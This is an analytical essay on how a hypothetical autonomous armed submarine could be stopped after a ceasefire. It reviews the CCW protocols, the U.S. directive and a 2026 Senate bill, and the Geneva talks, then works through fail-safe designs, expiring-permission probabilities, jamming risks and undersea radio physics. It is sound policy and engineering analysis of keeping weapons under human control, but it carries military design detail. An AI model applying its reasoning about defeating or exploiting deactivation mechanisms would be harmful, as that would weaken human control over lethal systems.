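The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, is unusual in setting numerical standards for how reliably a weapon must switch itself off. These standards apply to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which an army scatters by artillery, rocket or aircraft and so cannot easily record or collect. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Convention, so the standards mainly matter for states outside it.

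Each of these mines must have two mechanisms. The first destroys the mine, and no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is a backup that deactivates the mine when a component such as a battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines that only just meet the standard. By day 30, 900 have destroyed themselves. The standard allows only one to still work on day 120, so if no more self-destruct in the meantime, the backup must disable at least 99 of the remaining 100. Multiplying the two failure rates, 10% and 1%, also gives one in 1,000, but this calculation is valid only if the mechanisms fail independently. If damp or cold disables the timer and also keeps the battery from draining, more mines will still work than the calculation predicts.

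The standard works poorly in a ceasefire because the 30 days run from when the mines are laid, not from when the fighting ends. If the army scatters them the day before a two-week truce, all 1,000 may stay active throughout the truce and still comply. An automatic timer fixed before launch cannot respond to a ceasefire that the weapon's owner did not predict.

For other remotely delivered mines, such as those against vehicles, the Protocol sets no percentages. It requires, to the extent feasible, a mechanism and a backup that disable the mine when it no longer serves the military purpose it was laid for. This comes closer to what a ceasefire requires, because a mine's purpose can end on a particular day. But a mine cannot detect when its purpose has ended, so in practice a designer still has to choose how many days it stays active.

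None of this applies to the submarine, because the Protocol covers use on land, including beaches and river crossings, and article 1 expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea or in inland waterways. States have agreed on how often a small landmine may fail to shut down, but because of this exclusion they have no equivalent figure for a sea mine or a submarine with several torpedoes.

The landmine figures still show roughly what states considered achievable in 1996. In the invented case, the submarine's receiver has a 2% chance of being dead, 20 times the Protocol's limit of one in 1,000. A separate timer that failed at most one time in 20 would bring the combined risk down to that limit, if the timer and the receiver failed independently. But it would do so only when the timer ran out, which might be day 90.

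### Explosives that remain after the fighting

Protocol V to the same convention, adopted in 2003, deals with explosive remnants of war, meaning munitions that failed to explode or that a party left behind. After active hostilities end, whoever controls the affected territory must mark and clear them as soon as feasible. A party that used munitions in territory it does not control must help where feasible, for example with money, equipment or experts. The parties must also record what they used and where, as far as practicable, and pass the information on.

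Such rules would be useful for a lost submarine, but Protocol V applies only to the land and internal waters of states that have joined it. Internal waters include ports and river mouths, but not the high seas or even most of the sea close to a coast. If the submarine ran out of power on the high seas and sank with live torpedoes on board, Protocol V would not oblige anyone to look for it. If it drifted into a member state's harbour, the torpedoes could qualify as abandoned ordnance, which that state would have to clear.

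Protocol V also does not require an off switch. It encourages states to reduce the number of munitions that fail, but its main duties concern clearing munitions after the fighting, and it was written for munitions that stay where they landed.

### The American directive and a Senate bill

The United States has a rule specifically for autonomous weapons, though it is a matter of policy. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, a weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operators. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate the system's functions.

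The requirement to stop or ask a human works well for a weapon that has lost contact. The submarine cannot get human input at a depth of 200 metres, so it has to stop if its allotted time has run out. A designer who follows the directive makes the weapon stop by default when nobody answers.

An attack on day 33 falls within the 90-day timeframe the commander intended for the patrol. His intention changed on day 30, but he has no way to communicate this to the submarine. The directive therefore prevents the submarine from fighting indefinitely, but does not require it to stop for a ceasefire in the middle of its patrol. A shorter timeframe would help, and the directive lets the commander set its length.

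The directive also excludes mines. If the submarine had counted as a mine, the 1907 convention might have restricted it more, but the directive would not have applied. The same exclusion covers any mines that an American submarine leaves on the seabed. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can change or withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S.4697), a bill before the U.S. Senate, would turn much of this policy into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, and it went to the Committee on Armed Services. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

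The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use artificial intelligence in decisions about force. It is stricter than the directive in three ways that affect the submarine.

First, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits would have to stop the engagement until a commander and an operator had evaluated the problem. The directive lets it ask for input instead and continue once it gets an answer.

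Second, operators would need procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions", and feedback on the weapon's status in real time or close to it. A submarine that reports at most once a day would have difficulty meeting the feedback requirement.

The U.S. Senate bill's rule on lost communications would change the most. An armed uncrewed platform with degraded or lost communications could attack only targets that an authorized human had already selected. The directive has a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has chosen. The bill would extend it to autonomous weapons, and this would remove the main military reason for the hypothetical submarine, which is to find its own targets while deep and silent. The danger during a ceasefire is the same whether the silence is planned or not, but a navy lawyer could argue that communications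 are not "lost" if the submarine is silent according to plan. That reading would exempt the submarine from the rule for most of its patrol.

### The deactivation measure in the Geneva talks

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014, for most of that time in a Group of Governmental Experts, which in practice consists of national delegations. In 2023 they asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft after each round of talks.

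The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains five measures through which states should ensure human judgement and control. The fourth is to ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. The others are:

- a responsible chain of command
- limits on such matters as duration, area and the number of attacks
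- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- a defined perimeter, with only military objects as targets.

The chair circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and incorporated it into a draft final report on 7 July, according to an automatic transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). By then the text no longer included the restriction to military targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the remaining measures in full and to add a stricter rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

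Such a limit would be especially useful after a ceasefire. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. Unlike a warship, a requisitioned ferry could also return to civilian use once the fighting stopped, and a submarine with instructions from before the ceasefire would not detect the change.

The draft still included the measure on deactivation when the Group met for its last week. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) listed "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" a weapon among the parts of paragraph 36 that states should retain. This wording is a paraphrase, so it does not show whether the draft still contained "and/or".

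The text continued to change. The United Nations transcript for 3 September shows that the chair presented a revised draft and moved the debate on the role of humans to an informal meeting that evening. In the transcript for the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate referred to the measure on mission parameters as paragraph 36(d). That measure had been third in the December list, so the order had changed since then.

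The Group adopted its report by consensus on the same day. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs has since listed the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 on its page for the meeting (UNODA, 2026).

The text states adopted may differ from the December wording. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had brought at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The chair told the same meeting that the adopted elements include a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures for exercising it, but neither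 he nor Türkiye quoted the measure on deactivation. Anyone relying on that measure, or on its "and/or", needs to check the wording in CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

### Which weapons the measure would cover

The deactivation measure applies only to weapons that meet the Group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, and delegations spent much of the last week on this description. They broadly agreed that such a system can identify, select and engage a target without a human intervening in those tasks. They had more difficulty deciding how to treat weapons whose targets people have partly chosen in advance.

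Before the adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that the description covers a weapon if the people responsible for an attack have chosen only a category of targets and the weapon decides which members of it to attack, but not if those people have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The hypothetical submarine is covered because it may attack any enemy warship. A submarine ordered to sink one particular flotilla might not be, although it would be just as hard to reach on the day of a ceasefire.

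Norway's delegate had raised this problem on 31 August, arguing that systems with a specific target can still cause concern about human control if they run for a very long time or over a wide area. Norway accepted the narrower description as a compromise, partly because states may revisit it later. But for ending hostilities, the distinction should depend more on how long a weapon can operate out of contact than on how precisely someone described its target at launch.

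Sea mines may also fall outside a future instrument. According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, China's delegate said that weapons which a target sets off passively have existed since the First World War, and described them as non-autonomous. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons. If China's view prevails, the instrument could cover a submarine that lays mines and fires torpedoes but leave the mines to the 1907 rules.

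### What "and/or" permits

Under the December wording, a state could comply by building a weapon that people can deactivate in time, one with a mechanism that acts by itself, or one with both features.

There are good reasons to let a weapon have either an off switch or a self-destruct mechanism. A warship's close-in gun has an operator beside it who can turn it off, so it would make no sense to require the gun to destroy itself. A small loitering munition may fly for only half an hour, and a mechanism that destroys it when its fuel runs low may protect people better than an off switch that relies on a radio link an enemy can jam. Requiring both features in every weapon would add cost to many weapons that pose little risk after a ceasefire.

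The choice is a serious weakness for the submarine, because the navy could rely only on deactivation by order. The December text does not define "timely", so the navy could argue that one listening window a day is quick enough for a vessel that spends three months at sea. If the receiver failed, no other mechanism would stop the submarine.

Now suppose the navy relies only on a mechanism. A timer set for day 90 would comply, but the submarine could go on attacking for 60 days after the ceasefire, and the navy would have no way to stop it. The navy might not need a timer at all, because a flat battery counts as self-deactivation and every battery eventually runs flat. On that reading, almost any battery-powered weapon would comply without an added timer.

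To argue this, a state would have to ignore the rest of the list, which includes limits on how long the weapon operates. The measures are evidently meant to work together, but the text does not connect them or require the timer to be shorter than the longest period the commander could justify being out of contact with the weapon.

The wording would work better if the choice depended on the weapon. A weapon that cannot keep operating after its operator loses contact with it could have either feature, but one that spends days out of contact would need both, and would have to shut down within a set time after the last message. The ICRC takes a similar position.

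### Whether the measures are mandatory

The December text uses three different verbs in three consecutive paragraphs, and a government can find support in it for almost any position.

Human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure this judgement and control through the listed measures, among others ("inter alia"). They "must" take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account when designing, developing and using the weapons.

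A government that wants the measures to be binding can argue that control is necessary, that states achieve it through these measures, and that the last paragraph makes the list a duty. An opponent can reply that "should" makes the measures a recommendation, that "inter alia" allows other methods, and that taking a measure into account means only considering it. The second reading fits the text better. Even on that reading, a navy must show that it considered deactivation and had a reason for doing without it, which would be difficult for a weapon built to spend 90 days at sea.

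On 3 September, while explaining why he had deleted a different paragraph, on manufacturing and other matters, the chair said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening obligations states already had. The same difficulty affects any sentence in the text that partly restates existing law and partly goes beyond it.

Whether the deactivation measure restates existing law depends on how the duty to cancel an unlawful attack is read. If that duty already requires a means of cancelling, as the ICRC believes, the measure restates the law and its "should" is too weak. If the duty applies only where a means exists, the measure is new, and states that oppose new rules have reason to resist a stronger verb. Delegations also disagreed about the broader idea that people should still be able to intervene after launch, which matters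 more for taking back control than for stopping a weapon.

On 4 September, before the adoption, Türkiye stated that it understood "must" in the text to reflect only the obligations that each state already has. It also said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the treaty duty to cancel certain attacks, so on its reading the report could not indirectly impose that duty on it.

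Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide its forms and methods. This would let a state choose not to require an off switch.

Even states that liked the text did not regard it as law. Portugal and France both reminded the Group on 3 September that it was not negotiating a treaty. The report is therefore most useful as evidence of what 128 governments could accept as good practice. An injured state could cite it against a navy that had ignored deactivation altogether, but would still need a rule from another source to prove a breach.

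### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the parties use the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, due to run in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, to endorse the Group's elements and decide how to continue. Austria, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch wanted the conference to start negotiations on a binding treaty.

About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the conference ended at about 4:45 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

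The parties agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an international instrument. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS cited in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend a legal form for the instrument, including a binding protocol, but the parties are not committed to one.

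Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. In the CCW, a single state can block a decision even when a majority of that size supports it.

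The mandate goes further than the Group's previous one because the parties now have to produce an instrument, not just a list of elements for one. But even if the instrument is binding, it will not apply soon. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have consented to it. Amended Protocol II took about two and a half years from adoption to entry into force, and Protocol V took about three. If the parties finish in late 2028 and ratify at the same pace, a binding rule on deactivation would begin to apply in 2031, and only to the states that had accepted it.

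## Limits to build in before launch

Any binding rule on deactivation is years away, so for now each navy decides how its weapons will stop when nobody can reach them. The limits that make a weapon stop have to be in place when it leaves port. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes fail-safe mechanisms that designers build in and users adjust before launch. If the weapon leaves its permitted area, runs past its permitted time or malfunctions, the mechanism stops it, destroys it or sends it to a chosen place.

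Every such limit needs a trigger, such as a timer running out, and an action, such as self-destruction. The designer has to choose both. For the hypothetical submarine, the usual action would be to enter a safe state, such as disarmed and surfaced.

Whether a system is safe depends on the circumstances. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable risk for the current mode and surroundings. It states that a system with armed weapons can be in a safe state while it engages a target. An armed and silent submarine could therefore meet the definition on day 29 and fail it on day 30, even if nothing on board has changed.

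| Limit | Trigger | What it leaves in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Mission clock | A set time after launch | A working submarine in its safe state, with its weapons on board |
| Exhaustion of energy | The main battery runs flat | A dead vessel, sunk or adrift, with live explosives |
| Geographic boundary | The submarine's calculated position crosses a line | A submarine that has turned back or disarmed |
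| Cap on attacks | The last permitted attack | A disarmed submarine with any unused torpedoes |
| Self-destruction | A time or event that the designer chose | Wreckage, and live explosive if the charge fails |
| Self-neutralization | A time or event that the designer chose | An intact vessel that cannot fire but still contains explosive |
| Expiring permission | A set number of listening windows without a renewal | A submarine in its safe state, which a new message may be able to rearm |

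### Clocks and batteries

A mission clock ends a weapon's authority to attack after a set time. Ordinary drift hardly matters, because a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is off by less than three minutes after 90 days. A reset is much more serious. If a brief power loss on day 60 sends a 90-day count back to zero, an autonomous submarine stays armed until day 150.

To prevent this, the designer can store the elapsed time in memory that survives a power cut and add a second clock with its own battery. The submarine should disarm when either clock runs out or the two clearly differ. However, this means one faulty clock can end a good patrol early.

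Battery life is a cruder limit, because nobody knows in advance when the battery will run out. Suppose the submarine's battery lasts 90 days under way. If the submarine spends half its time on the seabed, where it uses a tenth as much power, the battery lasts about 164 days.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, describes a similar effect in LOCAAS, a loitering weapon for finding mobile missile launchers. The weapon could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, and a shorter flight left it fuel to search a larger area. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of striking the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

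A submarine with a flat battery and a live warhead is also dangerous. It can no longer surface, report its position or operate a disarming mechanism, but a torpedo or mine on board may still have its own power. Even if nothing on board can fire, the explosive remains, and a fishing crew could bring it up in a net or a salvage team could open the hull without knowing the condition of the firing circuit.

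The submarine should therefore keep some energy in reserve to disarm, surface and send a last report before its power runs out. The Department of Defense recommends isolating the platform's power from the firing circuits until the moment of intended use, and designing fuzes so that they cannot arm early if their electrical safety features fail. If engineers follow this advice, a loss of power leaves the weapons disconnected.

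### Boundaries and caps on attacks

A geographic boundary confines attacks to an area that the owner can announce. But a submerged vessel cannot receive satellite navigation signals, so it estimates its position from its own movements, and the error grows until the vessel gets a new position fix.

Suppose the error in the submarine's estimated position grows by one nautical mile a day and the patrol area is a circle with a radius of 50 miles. After ten days without a fix, the submarine could be ten miles outside the area while its computed position is still inside. The designer can prevent this by shrinking the permitted attack area as the uncertainty grows. After ten days the submarine could then attack only within 40 miles of the centre, which is 64% of the original area, and after 50 days it could not attack at all. The permitted area also has to shrink further to allow for the distance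 a torpedo can run after launch.

Two other faults need separate precautions. An enemy can transmit false satellite signals, so that the submarine miscalculates its position and resets its error estimate to zero. A submarine that loses propulsion can drift out of its area and would be unable to follow an instruction to turn back, so crossing the boundary has to disarm it.

A boundary helps after a ceasefire mainly because the owner can tell ships which waters to avoid. It does not protect an enemy frigate that passes through the patrol area on day 33.

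A cap on the number of attacks is the weakest limit on the day of a ceasefire, because it takes effect only after the submarine has attacked, and one attack is enough to break the ceasefire. The cap does limit the total harm, and a navy can enforce it physically by loading fewer torpedoes. A cap in software depends on what the designer counts as an attack, since two torpedoes fired at one ship could count as one or two. If the counter returns to zero after a restart, the submarine could also make the full number of attacks again.

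### Destroying the weapon or making it inert

Self-destruction suits a weapon that nobody expects to recover, but it can fail in two ways. The charge may not go off, or may only partly explode and leave damaged explosive on the seabed. Even for scattered anti-personnel landmines, states accepted a self-destruct mechanism that may fail one time in ten. The charge may also go off at the wrong moment and sink a passing ship or kill a recovery crew. During a ceasefire, an unexplained underwater explosion could look like an attack, and it would destroy the onboard records that might prove otherwise.

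Self-neutralization, or "sterilization" in American military usage, could work by breaking the firing circuit. This avoids an explosion and preserves the records, but it also leaves intact any secret equipment that an enemy might salvage. Nobody can see from outside whether it has worked. It also has to work on every weapon on board. If the mechanism has an independent 1% chance of failing on each of a submarine's four torpedoes, at least one torpedo would stay live in about 4% of cases.

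Either method works better in a well-chosen place. The Department of Defense advises planners to designate zones along the route for recovery, self-destruction or sterilization. It adds that whether a vehicle uses an alternative recovery point should depend on whether it has enough fuel or energy to return to the original one. For the submarine, a suitable zone would be away from shipping lanes and fishing grounds.

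Like the two mechanisms in a scattered landmine, these limits can fail together if they depend on the same component. If they all run on one computer, and a crash disables them all one time in 100, they will fail together at least that often. The same American guidance tells designers to minimize shared causes of failure. It also recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command pathway.

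### Expiring permission in the invented case

People set all of the preceding limits before launch, so those limits can't adjust to an unexpected ceasefire. Expiring permission lets the navy respond to one, because the submarine loses its authority to attack if the navy stops sending it regular messages.

In the invented case it would work as follows:

1. Before launch, the commander sets the number of consecutive missed windows that will end the permission.
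2. Each day the navy broadcasts a dated renewal. If the submarine receives it, the count of missed windows returns to zero.
3. If a window closes without a renewal, the count goes up by one.
4. When the count reaches the limit, a circuit that is separate from the targeting software disconnects the weapons, and the submarine enters its safe state.
5. On day 30 the navy stops sending renewals and sends the stop order instead. If the order gets through, the submarine disarms at once. If it does not, the submarine disarms when the count reaches the limit.

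A limit on missed windows works even if the receiver has failed. If the receiver had failed on day 21, just after the submarine's last report, a limit of seven would have disarmed the submarine on day 27, three days before the ceasefire.

However, the permission can also lapse by chance during a war. The submarine misses 20% of windows even with a working receiver, so it will eventually miss several in a row.

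To find how often this happens, let k be the number of consecutive misses that ends the permission, and let q(n) be the probability that n windows pass without such a run. Before the first message that the submarine receives, it may miss no windows, one window, or any number up to k − 1. Adding up these possibilities gives:

q(n) = 0.8 × [q(n−1) + 0.2 × q(n−2) + … + 0.2^(k−1) × q(n−k)]

where q(n) = 1 if n is smaller than k. For k = 2, this gives q(2) = 0.96 and q(3) = 0.928. Repeating the step up to 90 windows gives q(90) of about 0.044, so the chance of at least one wrongful lapse during the patrol is about 95.6%. A common shortcut, which treats runs of misses as rare and independent events, gives slightly lower figures: 94% for two windows and 43% for three.

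| Missed windows that end the permission | Chance of at least one wrongful lapse in 90 days | Day of disarming, if the last renewal arrived on day 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.6% | 31 |
| 3 | 43.9% | 32 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 33 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 34 |
| 7 | 0.09% | 36 |

The same setting determines how long the submarine can keep fighting after contact ends. If it receives neither the stop order nor another renewal, a limit of three windows disarms it the day before the frigate arrives on day 33. With a limit of four, whether it can sink the frigate depends on the hour the frigate passes. With a limit of seven, the permission almost never lapses by accident, but the submarine can still sink the frigate.

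### What a wrongful lapse costs

How much a 44% chance of a wrongful lapse matters depends on whether the next renewal can restore the permission. If a lapse is permanent, a limit of two windows ends the submarine's usefulness after 30 days on average. If the next renewal restores the permission, the same limit disarms the submarine for about three and a half of the 90 days, and a limit of three disarms it for less than one day.

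Three windows with a restorable permission therefore seems a good setting for this submarine. The navy gives up less than 1% of the armed patrol, and the submarine disarms within two days of the ceasefire. When the permission lapses, the submarine has to stay submerged with its weapons disconnected, because surfacing would reveal its position when the cause may be only a brief gap in reception.

A second, longer limit could then make the disarming permanent and bring the submarine to the surface. A submarine with a working receiver would miss ten windows in a row on fewer than one patrol in 100,000. Until the second limit takes effect, a message can rearm the submarine, so the navy has to make sure nobody can forge a message or replay an old one.

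These figures assume that each window is independent of the last, which is doubtful at sea. A long storm or a jammer can spoil several windows in a row. If the submarine still receives 80% of messages overall but has a 50% chance of missing a window after missing the previous one, a seven-window permission would lapse wrongly on about one patrol in eight, instead of fewer than one in 1,000. Before choosing a limit, the navy should measure during trials how long runs of missed messages last, because the average reception rate does not show this.

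### If the enemy blocks the messages

An enemy that learned of this arrangement could disarm the submarine without finding it by stopping the broadcasts for long enough, either by jamming them or by destroying the transmitter. The worry is realistic because jamming neutralized the armed drones and small reconnaissance drones of forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar in Libya in 2020, according to a UN panel of experts report reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

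One answer is to lengthen the interval. With a limit of seven windows, the enemy has to block every message for a week instead of three days, which is harder and gives the navy more time to restore its broadcasts. But the submarine can then keep fighting for up to a week after its last renewal.

Another option is to narrow the mission once renewals stop. The submarine might, for example, keep its permission to attack only in a small zone from which the navy has warned civilian ships away. Boulanin and colleagues similarly argue that the possibility of jamming increases the need for limits on targets and for a fail-safe mechanism. A narrower mission reduces the danger to neutral shipping, but an attack on an enemy warship inside the zone would still breach the ceasefire.

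The navy can also accept the loss. Countermeasures defeat some weapons in every war, and a disarmed submarine is still intact and may be usable again. For a weapon that spends 90 days out of sight, this is the most convincing answer. The loss is harder to accept if the navy depends on a few such submarines to hold off an invasion, since the enemy would probably jam them in the first days.

Jamming is also dangerous if the submarine can keep fighting without renewed permission. Anyone who wants the ceasefire to collapse can then block the stop order and wait for the submarine to attack.

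CNAS opposes a general requirement that humans supervise every weapon in real time and be able to deactivate it. It warns that such a rule could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. It gives the example of an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. The munitions strike within seconds, so a human veto over each would require 40 operators.

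This argument is persuasive for a weapon that finishes its work in seconds. A daily renewal is much less demanding, because one broadcast can cover a whole fleet and nobody has to watch individual attacks. But the worry about substitutes also applies at sea. A navy that finds expiring permission too restrictive may lay mines instead, which are even harder to call off.

### Weapons that stop when contact is lost, and weapons that continue

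Civil drones are usually in the first group. In *Link Loss (LTE)*, a draft operating procedure, Lamprecht describes an aircraft that automatically flies home when its link fails or deteriorates. He warns that this flight may harm people or damage property because no pilot is in control. An armed submarine that headed for its home port after losing contact would create a similar danger with live torpedoes on board, so a remote recovery point is safer.

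According to Topcon's manual for the Falcon 8+ drone, the lost-link procedure ends as soon as the connection returns, and the drone immediately follows the pilot's controls. This resembles a lapsed permission that the next renewal restores. The manual recommends a mode in which the drone holds its own height, so that the pilot can more easily react correctly when control suddenly returns.

Loitering munitions vary more. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) surveys 24 of them. Manufacturers generally say that a human operator approves each strike, and many advertise that the operator can "wave off" an attack if conditions change. But some of the munitions seem to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without approval. If the user had enabled that mode, such a munition might continue after losing contact.

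Israel Aerospace Industries makes both kinds of munition. The Harpy searches an area for radar signals and attacks their source autonomously on missions of up to nine hours, according to DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies*. The Harop also flies for nine hours, but an operator can supervise it remotely and abort the mission. Whether an operator can abort a mission is therefore partly a design choice, although Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

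The best-known case of a munition attacking without a data link is also uncertain. The UN panel wrote that weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". This describes the weapons' programming and does not establish that any of them attacked after losing contact. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously there (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*).

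Letting a weapon continue without contact is easier to defend when it will soon run out of fuel. The anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions that Bode and Watts surveyed can fly for 15 minutes to six hours. A Harpy launched just before a ceasefire could violate it for nine hours. The hypothetical submarine, whose only limit is a 90-day clock, could violate it for 60 days, which is 160 times as long.

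The Captor, an American mine that releases a torpedo, is an older example of a long-lasting weapon that needs no contact. CNAS considers its risk of unintended attacks extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. That reasoning holds during a war, but after a ceasefire the crews of enemy submarines also need protection, and they would not know where the minefields were.

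### What to record before launch

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, modelled on the medical directives in which patients set out their wishes before they become unable to decide. Commanders and experts would make the difficult decisions in advance, when they have time to think. For slow missions, such as long undersea patrols, Devitt suggests simulating the voyage at high speed so that people can judge weeks of machine behaviour in one sitting.

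The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a patient decides about his own body while a commander decides about other people's lives. A directive also covers only the situations its writers thought of, but a ceasefire during a 90-day patrol is easy to foresee, and the record would be useful if one came. With a limit of three windows, the officer on duty on day 30 could tell the other side that the submarine should disarm by day 32 if the mechanism works, even though nobody has heard from it.

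For the invented submarine, the designer and the commander should record:

- the permitted targets, the patrol area and the maximum number of attacks, with the margins for navigation error and torpedo range
- the date on which the authority to attack ends even if renewals continue, and what happens if a clock resets or two clocks disagree
- the number of missed windows that ends the permission, the trial data behind that number, the chance of a wrongful lapse and the longest time the submarine could attack after a ceasefire
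- whether a later renewal can restore the permission, and how long a silence makes disarming permanent
- the safe state for each trigger, including where the submarine goes, whether it surfaces, what happens to each weapon on board and how much energy it keeps in reserve
- which instruction takes priority if two conflict, for example if the submarine should go to a recovery point but does not have enough energy to reach it
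- how often each mechanism failed in tests, and which faults could disable several mechanisms at once
- the name of the officer who accepted the remaining risk.

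## Getting a stop order to a submerged weapon

An expiring permission with a limit of three windows would disarm the invented submarine by day 32. A stop order could disarm it on day 30, when the enemy warships set course for home. The order can travel thousands of miles through the air fairly easily, but the last few metres of water are hard to cross because seawater absorbs radio waves.

### Why seawater blocks radio

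The salt in seawater dissolves into ions, electrically charged particles that can move freely. A radio wave's electric field pushes these ions back and forth, so the wave loses energy with every metre it travels through the water. Lower frequencies lose less, according to the Australian electronics magazine Silicon Chip.

Engineers describe the loss by the skin depth, the distance over which the field falls to about 37% of its strength. In metres, the formula is:

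δ = 503 / √(σ × f)

where σ is the conductivity of the water in siemens per metre and f is the frequency in hertz. Space Academy, an Australian educational site, rounds 503 to 500 and gives a conductivity of 4 siemens per metre for seawater.

Navies broadcast to submarines at very low frequency (VLF), around 20,000 hertz. Seawater weakens a signal at that frequency by roughly 5 decibels per metre, which cuts its power to about a tenth every 2 metres. The US Navy once also used extremely low frequency (ELF), at 76 hertz, where the loss is only 0.3 decibels per metre.

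A 76-hertz signal therefore keeps about a thousandth of its power at a depth of 100 metres, whereas a 20,000-hertz (VLF) signal drops to that level at six metres. At 200 metres the VLF signal would have lost nearly 1,000 decibels, more than any transmitter could make up for. Higher frequencies fade even faster. *Surface Wave-Based Underwater Radio Communication* (2018) gives a skin depth of 3.8 centimetres at 50 million hertz, and communication satellites mostly use higher frequencies than that, so an antenna for satellite signals has to be out of the water.

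The formula leaves out the signal loss at the surface and assumes that the water is the same at every depth. Conductivity also varies with temperature and salt content. *Investigation on Radio Wave Propagation in Shallow Seawater* (2016) gives a typical value of 5 siemens per metre. At that conductivity, a submarine would have to bring its antenna about a tenth closer to the surface to receive the same signal.

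Distance from the transmitter matters much less than depth. Low-frequency waves travel between the earth's surface and the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles that begins 70 to 90 kilometres up, and some of their energy leaks into the sea along the way. An article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, puts their useful range in the thousands of nautical miles. A navy can therefore broadcast to a submarine without knowing where it is, even when its last position report is ten days old.

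### How the channels compare

| Channel | Depth of the antenna or sensor | Range | Data rate | Equipment on the weapon | Exposure to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLF radio | About 10 to 20 m | Thousands of nautical miles | About 50 bits a second | A loop or wire antenna, often on a towed buoy | Moderate, because the antenna has to be near the surface |
| ELF radio | 100 m or more | Most of the world's oceans | Very low, enough for a short code | A long trailing wire | Low |
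| Underwater sound | Any depth, though layers of warm and cold water can weaken the signal | Tens or hundreds of nautical miles | Low | An underwater microphone and a decoder | Low when listening, high when replying |
| Satellite link | Above the surface | Worldwide, if the satellites cover the area | High | A mast or a buoy | High, because radar or a camera may find the antenna |
| Relay vehicle | Any depth within range of the relay's sound | Unlimited to the relay, then as for sound | Low on the underwater stretch | As for sound | Low for the weapon, but the relay may give away the area |

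*Submarine Communications* (Singh and Pal, 1993) gives 8 to 10 metres as the depth at which an antenna can receive VLF signals, while Space Academy puts the probable maximum at 20 metres. The submarine itself can stay deeper if it floats a wire antenna or tows an antenna buoy, but someone may see the buoy or a fishing net may catch the cable.

A shore station can send a stop order quickly. *Very Low Frequency (VLF)*, an older page from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a rate of 50 baud for the American VLF broadcast, or about 50 bits a second in a simple code. At that rate, a 500-bit order would take ten seconds to send.

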